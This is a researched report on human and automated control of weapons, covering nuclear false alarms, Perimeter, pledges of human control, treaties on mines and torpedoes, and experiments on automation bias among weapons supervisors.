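The procedure for checking the alarm nevertheless caused some military activity. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The rules required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off when such a conference was called. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

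On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false messages recurred, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. An automatic check that engineers had installed after 3 June failed to stop the messages. This alert lasted 17 minutes. The engineers blamed a 46-cent chip, though Brown later told Carter that they could not make it fail again.

NORAD's own staff had never seen the false numbers, because their display received its data by another route and they could not see what they were sending to others. NORAD gave them a display of the outgoing data, removed missile counts from the test messages and added error-checking codes. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

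Other investigators found deeper problems. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report from the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, blamed poor management and computers unsuited to the task. Hart and Goldwater complained that the military had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers. The political scientist Scott Sagan regards the alarms as normal accidents, in Perrow's sense, and objects that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape. He adds that the same errors could have had worse results during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

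Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead crews to ignore a real one. The crews had seemed confused even after they recognised the error, and Hart and Goldwater doubted that they could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. An officer who dismissed every alarm in 1979 and 1980 would have been right each time, so the record from those years cannot show how well the crews would have recognised an attack.

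### The satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet case is more famous but much less well documented. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a new network of early-warning satellites. Oko signaled a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

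Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, the missile base and the sun were almost exactly in line when the alarm sounded. High clouds could then have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor and imitated the glow of a missile's exhaust. Forden and colleagues present this explanation as an inference, and it fits a Soviet decision the following year to watch the same missile fields with another satellite from a different angle, so that at least one of the two would be free of reflections.

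Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. According to Russia Matters, Petrov had ten minutes to decide, but he told the news agency TASS that he had called his superiors after two. He doubted the alarm mainly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected any American attack to be massive. He also distrusted the new satellites, and radar did not confirm the launches. In 2013 he said he had never been certain that the alarm was false.

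Nobody has published the Soviet investigation, so the story depends largely on interviews that Petrov and his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, gave from the 1990s onwards. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) lists contradictions in Petrov's interviews. In some, he said he was forbidden to use what the operators at the monitors told him, but in others he said their failure to see a missile helped him decide. He also gave several reasons for leaving the army. These contradictions concern his reasons for the decision and his later career more than the central facts of the alarm and his report. The article's case is weak in places, since it relies heavily on one retired general, Vasily Lata, and treats Western interest in Petrov as propaganda.

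Popular accounts go further, such as *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), whose headline suggests that Petrov may have saved the world. Petrov could not launch anything, and at least three levels of command above him would have assessed the warning. According to Lata, the satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the system for ordering a launch. Russia Matters reports that their alerts nevertheless went automatically to the General Staff.

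According to Chatham House, if Petrov had confirmed the attack, the leadership might have issued a "preliminary command", readying the chain of command to receive a launch order. Under Soviet plans, the launch itself would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, argued instead that leaders who expected an attack and had only minutes to decide would have retaliated on the warning alone. The records that might settle this are in Russian archives. On present evidence, Petrov made a good decision that reduced the danger, but nobody can show that war would have followed if he had confirmed the attack.

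### Human judgment and independent sensors

Petrov's reasoning would have been a poor guide on 3 June 1980, when the display showed 2,020 missiles, the kind of massive attack he would have believed was real. It would also have failed if the United States had really begun a war with a small strike. The American officers had a better method, which was to compare the computer's output with data directly from the sensors.

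A machine could have made that comparison too. A simple rule forbidding a launch unless satellites and radars separately detected an attack would have prevented a launch in all three cases. A machine that acted on NORAD's processed data alone would have treated the attack as real. People were most useful when something unforeseen happened, such as a test appearing on a live screen, and they had to work out why the evidence conflicted. But the crew of the Vincennes also had correct data and failed to use them, so having a person in the loop does not guarantee a correct decision.

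These alarms are also a biased sample, because if people had once failed to stop one, there might be no records or researchers left to study it. A record of eighteen months, or even forty years, in which duty officers recognised every error cannot establish that the chance of a disastrous mistake is low enough.

### Perimeter

In the same years, the Soviet Union was building Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", a system that gave machines a larger role. Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles fired from nearby submarines could kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union would still retaliate if that happened.

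Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop it, described how it worked:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they find some, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff. If it can, and no further signs of attack appear for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down.
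4. If the link is dead, the system gives the authority to launch to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.

These officers can then fire command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles. On this account, one person switches Perimeter on and the officers decide whether to fire, but a machine determines when the power to fire passes to them. The officers would have almost no way to check the machine's result, because they would be cut off from their commanders and would know mainly that the machine had calculated that those commanders were dead.

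Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on a quick decision. The argument is serious because haste was the main danger in every alarm described above. It holds only if the sensors do not register something else as a nuclear attack and communications do not fail for some other reason at the same moment.

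Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. General Varfolomey Korobushin said in 1992 that it would launch all the missiles by itself once someone had activated it. General Andrian Danilevich said the same year that the leadership had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Most later accounts, including the National Security Archive's, describe a semi-automatic system with officers in the bunker. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still operating, but outsiders do not know how Russia has modified it.

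### Pledges of human control

The nuclear powers began making promises about AI four decades after these alarms. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

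The word "informing" could cover warning systems and the software that advises a president. How much the promise covers depends largely on the word "critical", which the three governments did not define. A duty officer's judgment that a radar signal is false may well be critical. The software that selects the signals the officer sees may be just as important, but a government could call it technical support.

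President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower formula in Lima in November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement. The wording does not mention warning, targeting, decision support or the transmission of orders. Either country could let an AI model assess satellite data, estimate the size of an attack and recommend a response without breaking the promise, as long as its leader made the final choice.

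American law is more specific about some of these steps. In a defence act of December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from commanders and the requirement of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The provision creates no penalty and sets no standard for warning systems. Senators have since drafted an outright ban on AI-initiated nuclear launch, which is discussed later with other national rules.

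The gap matters because the US military wants to use AI in the steps before the decision. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions. But in the false alarms, the errors arose before any leader had a decision to make. Officers caught them in 1980 because they could look at the sensor data separately. A model that merged all the data into one assessment would be another shared component, and its errors could be harder to find than a wrong digit. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, notes that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain those conclusions are correct. Experiments with language models in simulated nuclear crises, covered later, raise further doubts about their advice.

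Russia joined neither the 2022 nor the 2024 statement. Its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but that rule does not mention AI. In May 2024, an American official publicly urged Russia and China to match the Western pledge, but only China did so, and only in part.

Some nuclear-armed states have resisted attempts to widen the promise of human control. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It covered more than the Lima formula, which concerned only the final decision to use the weapons. More than a hundred states supported the resolution, but several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, voted against it.

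The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences offer another route, but they adopt documents by consensus. The 2022 conference ended without an agreed document after Russia objected to passages about a nuclear power plant in Ukraine, so the Western pledge remained a promise by three governments. The conference scheduled for April and May 2026 also required consensus, so Russia or China could block any text on AI. Even an agreed text would have been only a political commitment, because a review conference cannot amend the treaty by adopting a final document.

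The United States and China also held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. After a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump in September 2026, the two governments announced a new dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They planned the next exchange by November. It is unclear whether the dialogue will cover military systems, let alone nuclear warning.

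### Why the narrow promise was easier

A promise to keep the final nuclear decision under human control requires little change from a government. Presidents do not want to give up their authority over nuclear weapons, and existing procedures already require people to order and carry out a launch. The Lima formula therefore did not require either country to remove a weapon or change a plan. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and none of them needs to fire one within ten seconds, whereas a warship may need to fire at a missile that quickly. A general limit on autonomous weapons would affect many more states and take away equipment that their forces already use.

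Keeping the promise of human control could become riskier for a government that came to fear, as Soviet leaders did, that an attack would kill everyone with authority to respond. It would then have a reason to automate more of its response and keep the details secret, although it might also advertise the system's existence to deter an attack.

None of the pledges includes a means of verification. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but the human role in a launch depends on secret procedures, software and communications, some of which a government could change without altering anything visible from outside. Former Soviet officials have described Perimeter since the early 1990s, but outsiders still cannot establish whether it ever had a fully automatic mode.

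## Mines, torpedoes and the older treaties on weapons that act alone

In 1907 governments first agreed to limit a weapon that acts without a person, the naval mine. A contact mine explodes when a hull strikes it, when the crew that laid it may be hundreds of miles away. Although a mine is not intelligent, it raises the same problem as a loitering munition that its operators cannot recall. The rules on mines and torpedoes are also better evidence than the nuclear pledges of whether such limits hold, because states have since used mines and torpedoes in war.

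### Drifting mines and the one-hour rule

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, the two navies anchored some 3,000 to 5,000 contact mines around Port Arthur, a Russian-held harbour in northern China. The mines' chains corroded or wore through, especially in winter storms, and the mines drifted away, some as far as Japan. A Navy memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906) explains why crews often had no warning. A mine floated in plain view if its chain snapped near the top, but if the chain snapped near the seabed, the weight of the chain held the mine under the surface, where no lookout could see it.

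The memorandum lists nineteen ships that these mines destroyed between 1904 and 1906, twelve of them from neutral countries. In September 1905 an American squadron steamed past the Shantung headland. An hour later a merchant ship on the same course struck a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing sixteen people. The Press Association's *The Hague Convention*, a cable from the 1907 peace conference, includes the claim that mines killed hundreds of Chinese fishermen and sailors during the war.

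The US government did not want a complete ban, because mines were a cheap way to defend its long coast. It argued that a navy could use mines only if it had reasonable control over where and when they were dangerous. The ICRC now proposes a similar rule for autonomous weapons. The US government also rejected the argument that a navy could simply pay for any neutral ship it sank, because nobody could tell whose mine had sunk the ship.

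The US Naval War College had proposed allowing unanchored mines that became harmless after "a limited time". The Navy Department replied that governments would interpret those words very differently, and preferred to ban unanchored mines outright.

At The Hague, Britain also wanted to abolish floating mines, and China supported it. The Spectator (1907) reported that Russia and Japan agreed, even though their recent war had caused the problem. Germany's chief delegate promised only that his country would not use such mines except in case of "imperative necessity". Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), which summarises a workshop of legal experts, describes the outcome as a compromise between the dominant navies and rising ones, which wanted mines to slow a pursuer or enforce a blockade.

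Hague Convention VIII, whose text the U.S. State Department has published, forbids three things:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them;
- anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose;
- torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

An hour was long enough for a fleeing warship to drop mines behind it and escape. Setting an exact limit also avoided the arguments that the Navy Department had expected over the phrase "a limited time".

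Other articles were much weaker. One prohibited mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a navy could comply by naming a second purpose. Germany and France refused to accept even that article, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*. States with older mines had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention applied to a war only if every country fighting in it had joined.

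### The rules in two world wars

That last condition made the convention inapplicable in 1914, because Russia had not joined. No war since 1907 has strictly met the condition. Governments have followed some of the rules voluntarily, but their overall record is poor.

Before the First World War, Germany planned to mine English ports as soon as fighting began, to delay the British fleet's mobilisation, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925). Within a day of Britain's entry into the war, a German ship was laying mines off the Suffolk coast, and they sank a British cruiser the next morning. In September 1914 Italy, still neutral, protested that Austrian floating mines had destroyed Italian fishing boats. In 1918 the United States and Britain laid about 70,000 anchored mines between Scotland and Norway. The convention did not limit how many anchored mines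 a navy could lay, but it required their removal after the war, and the two navies swept the field.

The 1907 convention covers only contact mines, so it did not cover the magnetic mines that Germany laid in the Second World War. These rested on the seabed and exploded when a steel ship passed overhead. In November 1939 such mines sank the Simon Bolivar, a liner from the neutral Netherlands, killing more than 80 people. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, concludes that the mining campaigns of both world wars clearly showed that the 1907 rules were insufficient.

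Navies probably followed the torpedo rule more closely, since a torpedo that ran out of fuel usually sank anyway. Complying required almost nothing of them, so this shows little about the power of the treaty.

The convention remains a legal standard despite its poor wartime record. The experts at Chatham House considered it customary law, which binds even states that never joined. Pedrozo (2024), in *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict*, applies it to the moored and floating contact mines that sailors have seen in the Black Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the drifting mines, so assigning responsibility remains as hard as the US Navy found it in 1906.

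The experts relaxed the physical limit for more advanced mines. They reasoned that a mine that can tell targets apart does not need to become harmless when it breaks loose, because its owner should have programmed it to attack only lawful targets. This replaces a requirement that can be tested on a workbench with trust in the mine's sensors and programming.

### The torpedo that sank USS Tang

Even without a treaty, navies had reason to limit weapons that endangered their own crews. On the night of 24 to 25 October 1944, the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged Japanese transport in the Formosa Strait. The crew had spent about an hour checking it and another torpedo, and the steering had moved freely. The torpedo curved left as soon as it came out of the tube, ran in a tight circle and hit the submarine near the stern about twenty seconds later. Nine of the 87 men on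 board survived.

The torpedo was a Mark 18, which a gyroscope was supposed to hold on a straight course. It did not search for targets, so the accident was a malfunction and not an error in choosing a target. According to the U.S. Navy's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the torpedo's one safeguard against exploding too close to the submarine was a small propeller, turned by the passing water, which armed the warhead after about 200 yards of travel. The propeller measured how far the torpedo had travelled through the water, not how far it was from the submarine. At its rated speed of 29 knots, the torpedo would have covered about 325 yards in twenty seconds, so it was armed when it came back.

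The Navy's postwar report notes that engineers were developing a device to prevent circular runs. NavWeaps describes such a feature in the specifications for the later Mark 35 torpedo. The fix came slowly, even though every submariner had reason to want it. Another American submarine, Tullibee, had probably sunk in the same way seven months before Tang. The older Mark 14 also tended to run in circles, and *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) says the Navy never completely solved the problem.

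Homing torpedoes resembled today's autonomous weapons more closely than mines did, and they had limits from the beginning. The American Mark 24, which aircraft began dropping on German submarines in 1943, had four underwater microphones around its body. Its circuits compared the sound from left and right and from above and below, then steered the torpedo towards the louder side. It could not tell a submarine's propeller from a friendly warship's.

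The designers of the Mark 24 torpedo gave it a "ceiling" rather than trying to make it distinguish between vessels, according to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*. If the torpedo rose above about 40 feet, its depth control took over from the homing system, so it could not reach a ship on the surface. A version for submarines, the Mark 27, had a floor that kept it from diving on the submarine that had launched it. Allied aircraft also did not drop homing torpedoes while working with surface ships. One torpedo still chased the British carrier HMS Biter, but the Mark 24 sank 37 submarines despite these restrictions.

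A torpedo's depth ceiling needs only a pressure gauge, which is far more reliable than a system for recognising friendly forces. The Patriot that destroyed the Tornado had no such restriction and relied on a target profile that fitted a friendly aircraft. The ceiling also protected the navy that paid for it, whereas a mine that becomes harmless when its mooring breaks mainly protects other countries' fishermen. This is probably why engineers introduced the limits on torpedoes, while diplomats negotiated those on mines.

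### Landmines that expire

Landmines caused the same trouble, and they can stay dangerous for decades. In 1996 the CCW's members amended its protocol on mines and set limits in days and percentages. The strictest apply to mines that an army scatters from aircraft or fires from artillery, since nobody can record exactly where each one lands. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *CCW Amended Protocol II* notes that these mines must have one mechanism that destroys the mine after a set time and another, called self-deactivation, that makes it inoperable when a part it depends on, such as a battery, runs out.

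Article 3 of *Amended Protocol II* requires mines to comply strictly with a technical annex. Under the annex, at least 90 per cent of activated scattered anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

The second limit depends on the back-up. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in exactly 10 per cent of mines, the self-deactivation feature may fail in only 1 per cent of those:

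0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001.

As with nuclear warning sensors, this holds only if the two failures are unrelated. But a shared fault is less dangerous here, because a mine that needs electricity to fire becomes inert when its battery dies.

An army can also test whether its mines comply, though the test is expensive. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 will still work after 120 days, testers would have to lay about 3,000 and find none working. If one in 1,000 did still work, the chance of finding none among 3,000 would be about 5 per cent.

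The protocol has large gaps. Soldiers may lay long-lived anti-personnel mines by hand if they fence, mark and guard the area. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need the two mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Governments tried for years to tighten the rules on anti-vehicle mines but failed to agree. The most controversial issues were how long the mines stay active and how detectable they are, according to a 2006 negotiating paper kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. States could also defer the technical requirements for mines they already had for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in 1998, a firmer limit than the "as soon as possible" of 1907. Belarus invoked this option, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

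The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted these limits. The limits suit a modern army, which may need to advance through ground it has mined, and they prohibit few of the mines it would want to scatter. People living near minefields are still exposed to the dangers the limits don't cover.

### Blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions

Three other treaties prohibit whole types of weapon. The CCW's members banned blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army had used them widely. A Chinese company had begun advertising one that year, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the same autumn. The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily or burn drones.

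Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers because it came early and has lasted. No state is known to have fielded these lasers in large numbers. There have been some disputes, as in 2018, when the United States accused China of injuring two airmen's eyes with a laser near Djibouti, which China denied. The ban's success is weaker evidence for a treaty on autonomous weapons than it looks, because armies gave up a weapon of doubtful value and kept every kind of laser they considered useful. They would lose far more by giving up autonomy, which helps a drone when an enemy jams its radio link.

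The 1997 Ottawa convention bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that expire. A group of governments led by Canada considered the amended protocol too weak and negotiated the convention outside the CCW to avoid that forum's consensus rule, which also governs the current talks on autonomous weapons. The convention had 166 members at its largest, and they have destroyed more than 55 million mines, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

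The convention is relevant to automated control because it defines banned mines by how they are triggered. It bans mines that explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", without anyone deciding to fire, but permits mines that a soldier fires by hand. The Claymore, an American mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, is therefore lawful when a soldier triggers it and unlawful when a tripwire does.

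The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions takes almost the opposite approach to autonomy. A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act like landmines. The treaty bans them but exempts a munition if it meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target;
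- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each can also deactivate itself electronically.

One example is the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that descend by parachute while their sensors scan the ground for armoured vehicles. Each submunition fires at a vehicle it detects. Nobody selects that vehicle, so the submunition fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The negotiators exempted such weapons because aiming at one vehicle seemed less dangerous to civilians than scattering bombs over a field.

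That exemption is a useful precedent for governments that would rather regulate autonomous weapons than ban them, but it is less helpful on how to judge a sensor. An inspector can count submunitions, weigh them and check for a self-destruct mechanism. The requirement to detect a single target, however, does not specify how often the sensor must be right or how well it must distinguish a tank from a bus.

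### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the Ottawa convention on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Ukraine, which was already using anti-personnel mines against the Russian invasion, declared that it was suspending its obligations. Other members disputed this, because the convention does not allow suspension and does not let a country at war complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends.

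The governments that left gave similar reasons. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend their territory. They promised to keep following international humanitarian law. Russia never joined the convention and has mined large areas of Ukraine, so these countries saw themselves as observing a limit that their most likely enemy ignored.

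Supporters of the convention reply that about 160 members remain, and that only 3 per cent have left, openly and with the required six months' notice. But the low percentage overstates the convention's success, because most of its members do not expect an invasion. Of the eight members that had a land border with Russia, five left and Ukraine declared a suspension. The other two are Norway, which chose to stay, and Belarus, which is Russia's ally. The limit mostly failed among the members with the strongest reason to want mines, though Norway's decision shows that leaving was not inevitable.

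The five countries that left the Ottawa convention still belong to the amended protocol of 1996, so any anti-personnel mines they scatter must destroy or deactivate themselves. The United States supplied Ukraine with mines of that general kind from late 2024, and American officials stressed that the batteries would run out within two weeks. The Ottawa convention does not exempt mines that expire, so Ukraine broke its commitment by using them. At least among countries that wanted to appear responsible, the protocol kept more of its influence in this war than the stricter Ottawa convention did.

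### From timers to software

The limits that have lasted best are mostly physical and easy for an army to accept. They make a weapon stop working after a certain time or outside a certain area, and often they also benefit its owner. A torpedo that cannot turn back, for example, is safer for the submarine crew that fires it. A ban on a useful weapon, like the Ottawa convention, lasted where members felt safe. None of these treaties shows that states will give up a weapon they expect to need against an enemy that keeps it.

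Some of this applies directly to autonomous weapons. A loitering munition with a battery that lasts half an hour cannot search for targets for longer than that, whatever its software does. Designers can also restrict where it flies, as they restricted the depth of the Mark 24. Neither limit requires anyone to understand how the weapon recognises a target.

The comparison with mines no longer holds when the limit is in software, which is much harder to inspect than a timer. To keep 10,000 mines active for longer, an army would have to open or replace each one. It could remove a software rule from 10,000 drones with one update, and someone examining a drone the week before would have found nothing wrong.

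Target-recognition software is also harder to test than a mine's timer. Apart from the effects of cold and damp, a timer works much the same in a field in Poland as on a test range, so testers can learn its failure rate. The software's failure rate depends on what it encounters, as the Patriot's did. A rule that allowed one wrong target in 1,000 would therefore mean little unless it also specified the place, the weather, the enemy's decoys and the number of civilians nearby.

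Banning a type of weapon is also difficult when one machine can belong to two types. The Ottawa convention can ban Claymore mines set off by a tripwire and allow those set off by a soldier because the tripwire is a separate object that soldiers must install and others can find. On a drone such as Anduril's Altius, the equivalent of the tripwire may be a setting in a menu.

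## Experiments on people who supervise automated weapons

Governments that cannot build a limit into a weapon usually rely on a person to stop its mistakes. The protection this gives depends on how often the person notices them. Psychologists have measured this since the 1990s, first with pilots and students and more recently with soldiers. In one form of automation bias, called an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation. In the other, an error of omission, the person misses something because the machine gave no alert. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's recommendation that is better than their own judgment.

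### Cockpits and missile displays

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The gauges were always accurate, and the aid usually was. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When it gave a wrong instruction, they made the wrong response about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges showed the correct information.

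Professional pilots also made these errors. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about 55 per cent of failures the automation did not report. Almost all shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed no fire.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied this work to weapons. The US Navy was developing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and Cummings tested a rough mock-up of a display that helped them choose which missile to send to a new target. She found signs of automation bias, and more automation did not reliably improve the operators' performance. An operator given a single answer has less reason to examine the alternatives than one given a list. The mock-up was too simple to show how large the effect would be on a real ship.

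### AI advice on identifying aircraft

The largest experiment on military decisions, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had 9,000 participants, all ordinary adults, in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant looked at ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds for each to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, which was wrong half the time, from what they were told was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

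Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed about 20 per cent of their answers, those with a moderate amount changed 25 per cent and those with the most changed 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

These figures measure how often people changed their minds, including when the advice was right, so they are not error rates. Most participants were also barely able to do the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. People who are guessing can reasonably take advice, but a trained radar operator would have more reason to resist it.

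Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample, using the easier rounds, in which participants could spot bad advice by looking carefully at the picture. After adjustment for differences such as practice scores and attitudes to AI, the cadets followed the AI in 8.3 per cent of the cases where it was wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), and the comparison group did so in 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3).

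Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Other differences between the cadets and the public could also explain the result. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice against the public's 52 per cent, and a statistical adjustment may not remove that advantage completely. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, by which time chatbots had made AI's mistakes much more familiar.

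The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training". Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was no more accurate when it came with that description, so the result also shows that officers may believe an assurance they cannot check.

The same study reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, but this figure is probably misleading. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so the figure would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. It apparently includes everyone who kept an answer that the AI had agreed with.

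### Experiments with military personnel

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. They used it in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if they expected many civilian casualties or heavy damage. More detailed information removed the difference, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study.

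This is the best evidence against the common claim that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. However, it compares trust in a machine with trust in an officer, and a soldier could trust the machine less than the officer and still approve too many of the wrong targets it recommends. It is also unclear whether the added detail helped, because greater trust in a system is an improvement only if the system is right.

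*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment that directly measured wrong shots. Trainee officers were asked to protect a patrol with a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each 20-second video clip showed a stranger with either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips had labels like those of an AI system that identifies objects, and some of the labels were wrong. According to *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues), 81 trainees each watched 12 clips.

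Correct, incorrect and missing labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees made the right decision, even in blurred video. The task was not easy. In one series, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. When the video was clear, the labels were wrong and the stranger wore military clothing, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if he had a rifle but only 32 per cent if he had the camera, meaning that trainees would shoot the man with the camera about two times in three. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the trainees seem to have trusted their own eyes.

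The trainees knew the labels might be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting them after noticing the first mistake. They also had plenty of time. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

### A supervisor with 110 alarms

A supervisor's overall effect depends on how many false alarms the machine raises as well as how well the supervisor checks them. Suppose that an air defence system follows 10,000 tracks, or moving objects, of which 10 are hostile. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

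0.99 × 10 = 9.9 real alarms

0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 false alarms

Only 9 per cent of the roughly 110 alarms are real, although the classifier is 99 per cent accurate on both kinds of track. As in the Patriot's record, this is because nearly everything in the sky is harmless. If the system fired at every alarm, it would make about 100 wrong attacks. A supervisor who passes every real alarm would reduce this to about 10 by rejecting 90 per cent of the false ones, or to about 50 by rejecting half of them.

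Time pressure can turn the better supervisor into the worse one. Suppose that each check takes 30 seconds, so that checking all 110 alarms takes 55 minutes. If the supervisor has time to check only a share *c* of the alarms, and the system fires at the rest, as it would with a human on the loop, the number of wrong attacks is about

100 × (1 − 0.9*c*).

With a human in the loop, the system does not fire in response to alarms that the human has not checked. This prevents mistaken attacks but lets hostile aircraft or missiles through.

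| Time available | Alarms checked | Wrong attacks, human on the loop | Wrong attacks, human in the loop | Real alarms left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 minutes | 110 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 51 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 84 | 2 | 8 |

A rule that requires human approval therefore protects friendly aircraft and civilians even when the supervisor is overwhelmed, but it may leave the defended ship or town more exposed to attack. Thirty seconds for each check may also be generous, since approvals for some targets in Gaza reportedly took about 20 seconds.

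Hurried supervisors may do every check less well, rather than skipping some and doing the rest properly as the example assumes. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Participants had less time in those rounds, the aircraft were more heavily hidden, and the rounds always came last, so the effect of time alone is unclear. In an experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people under time pressure used the automation more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

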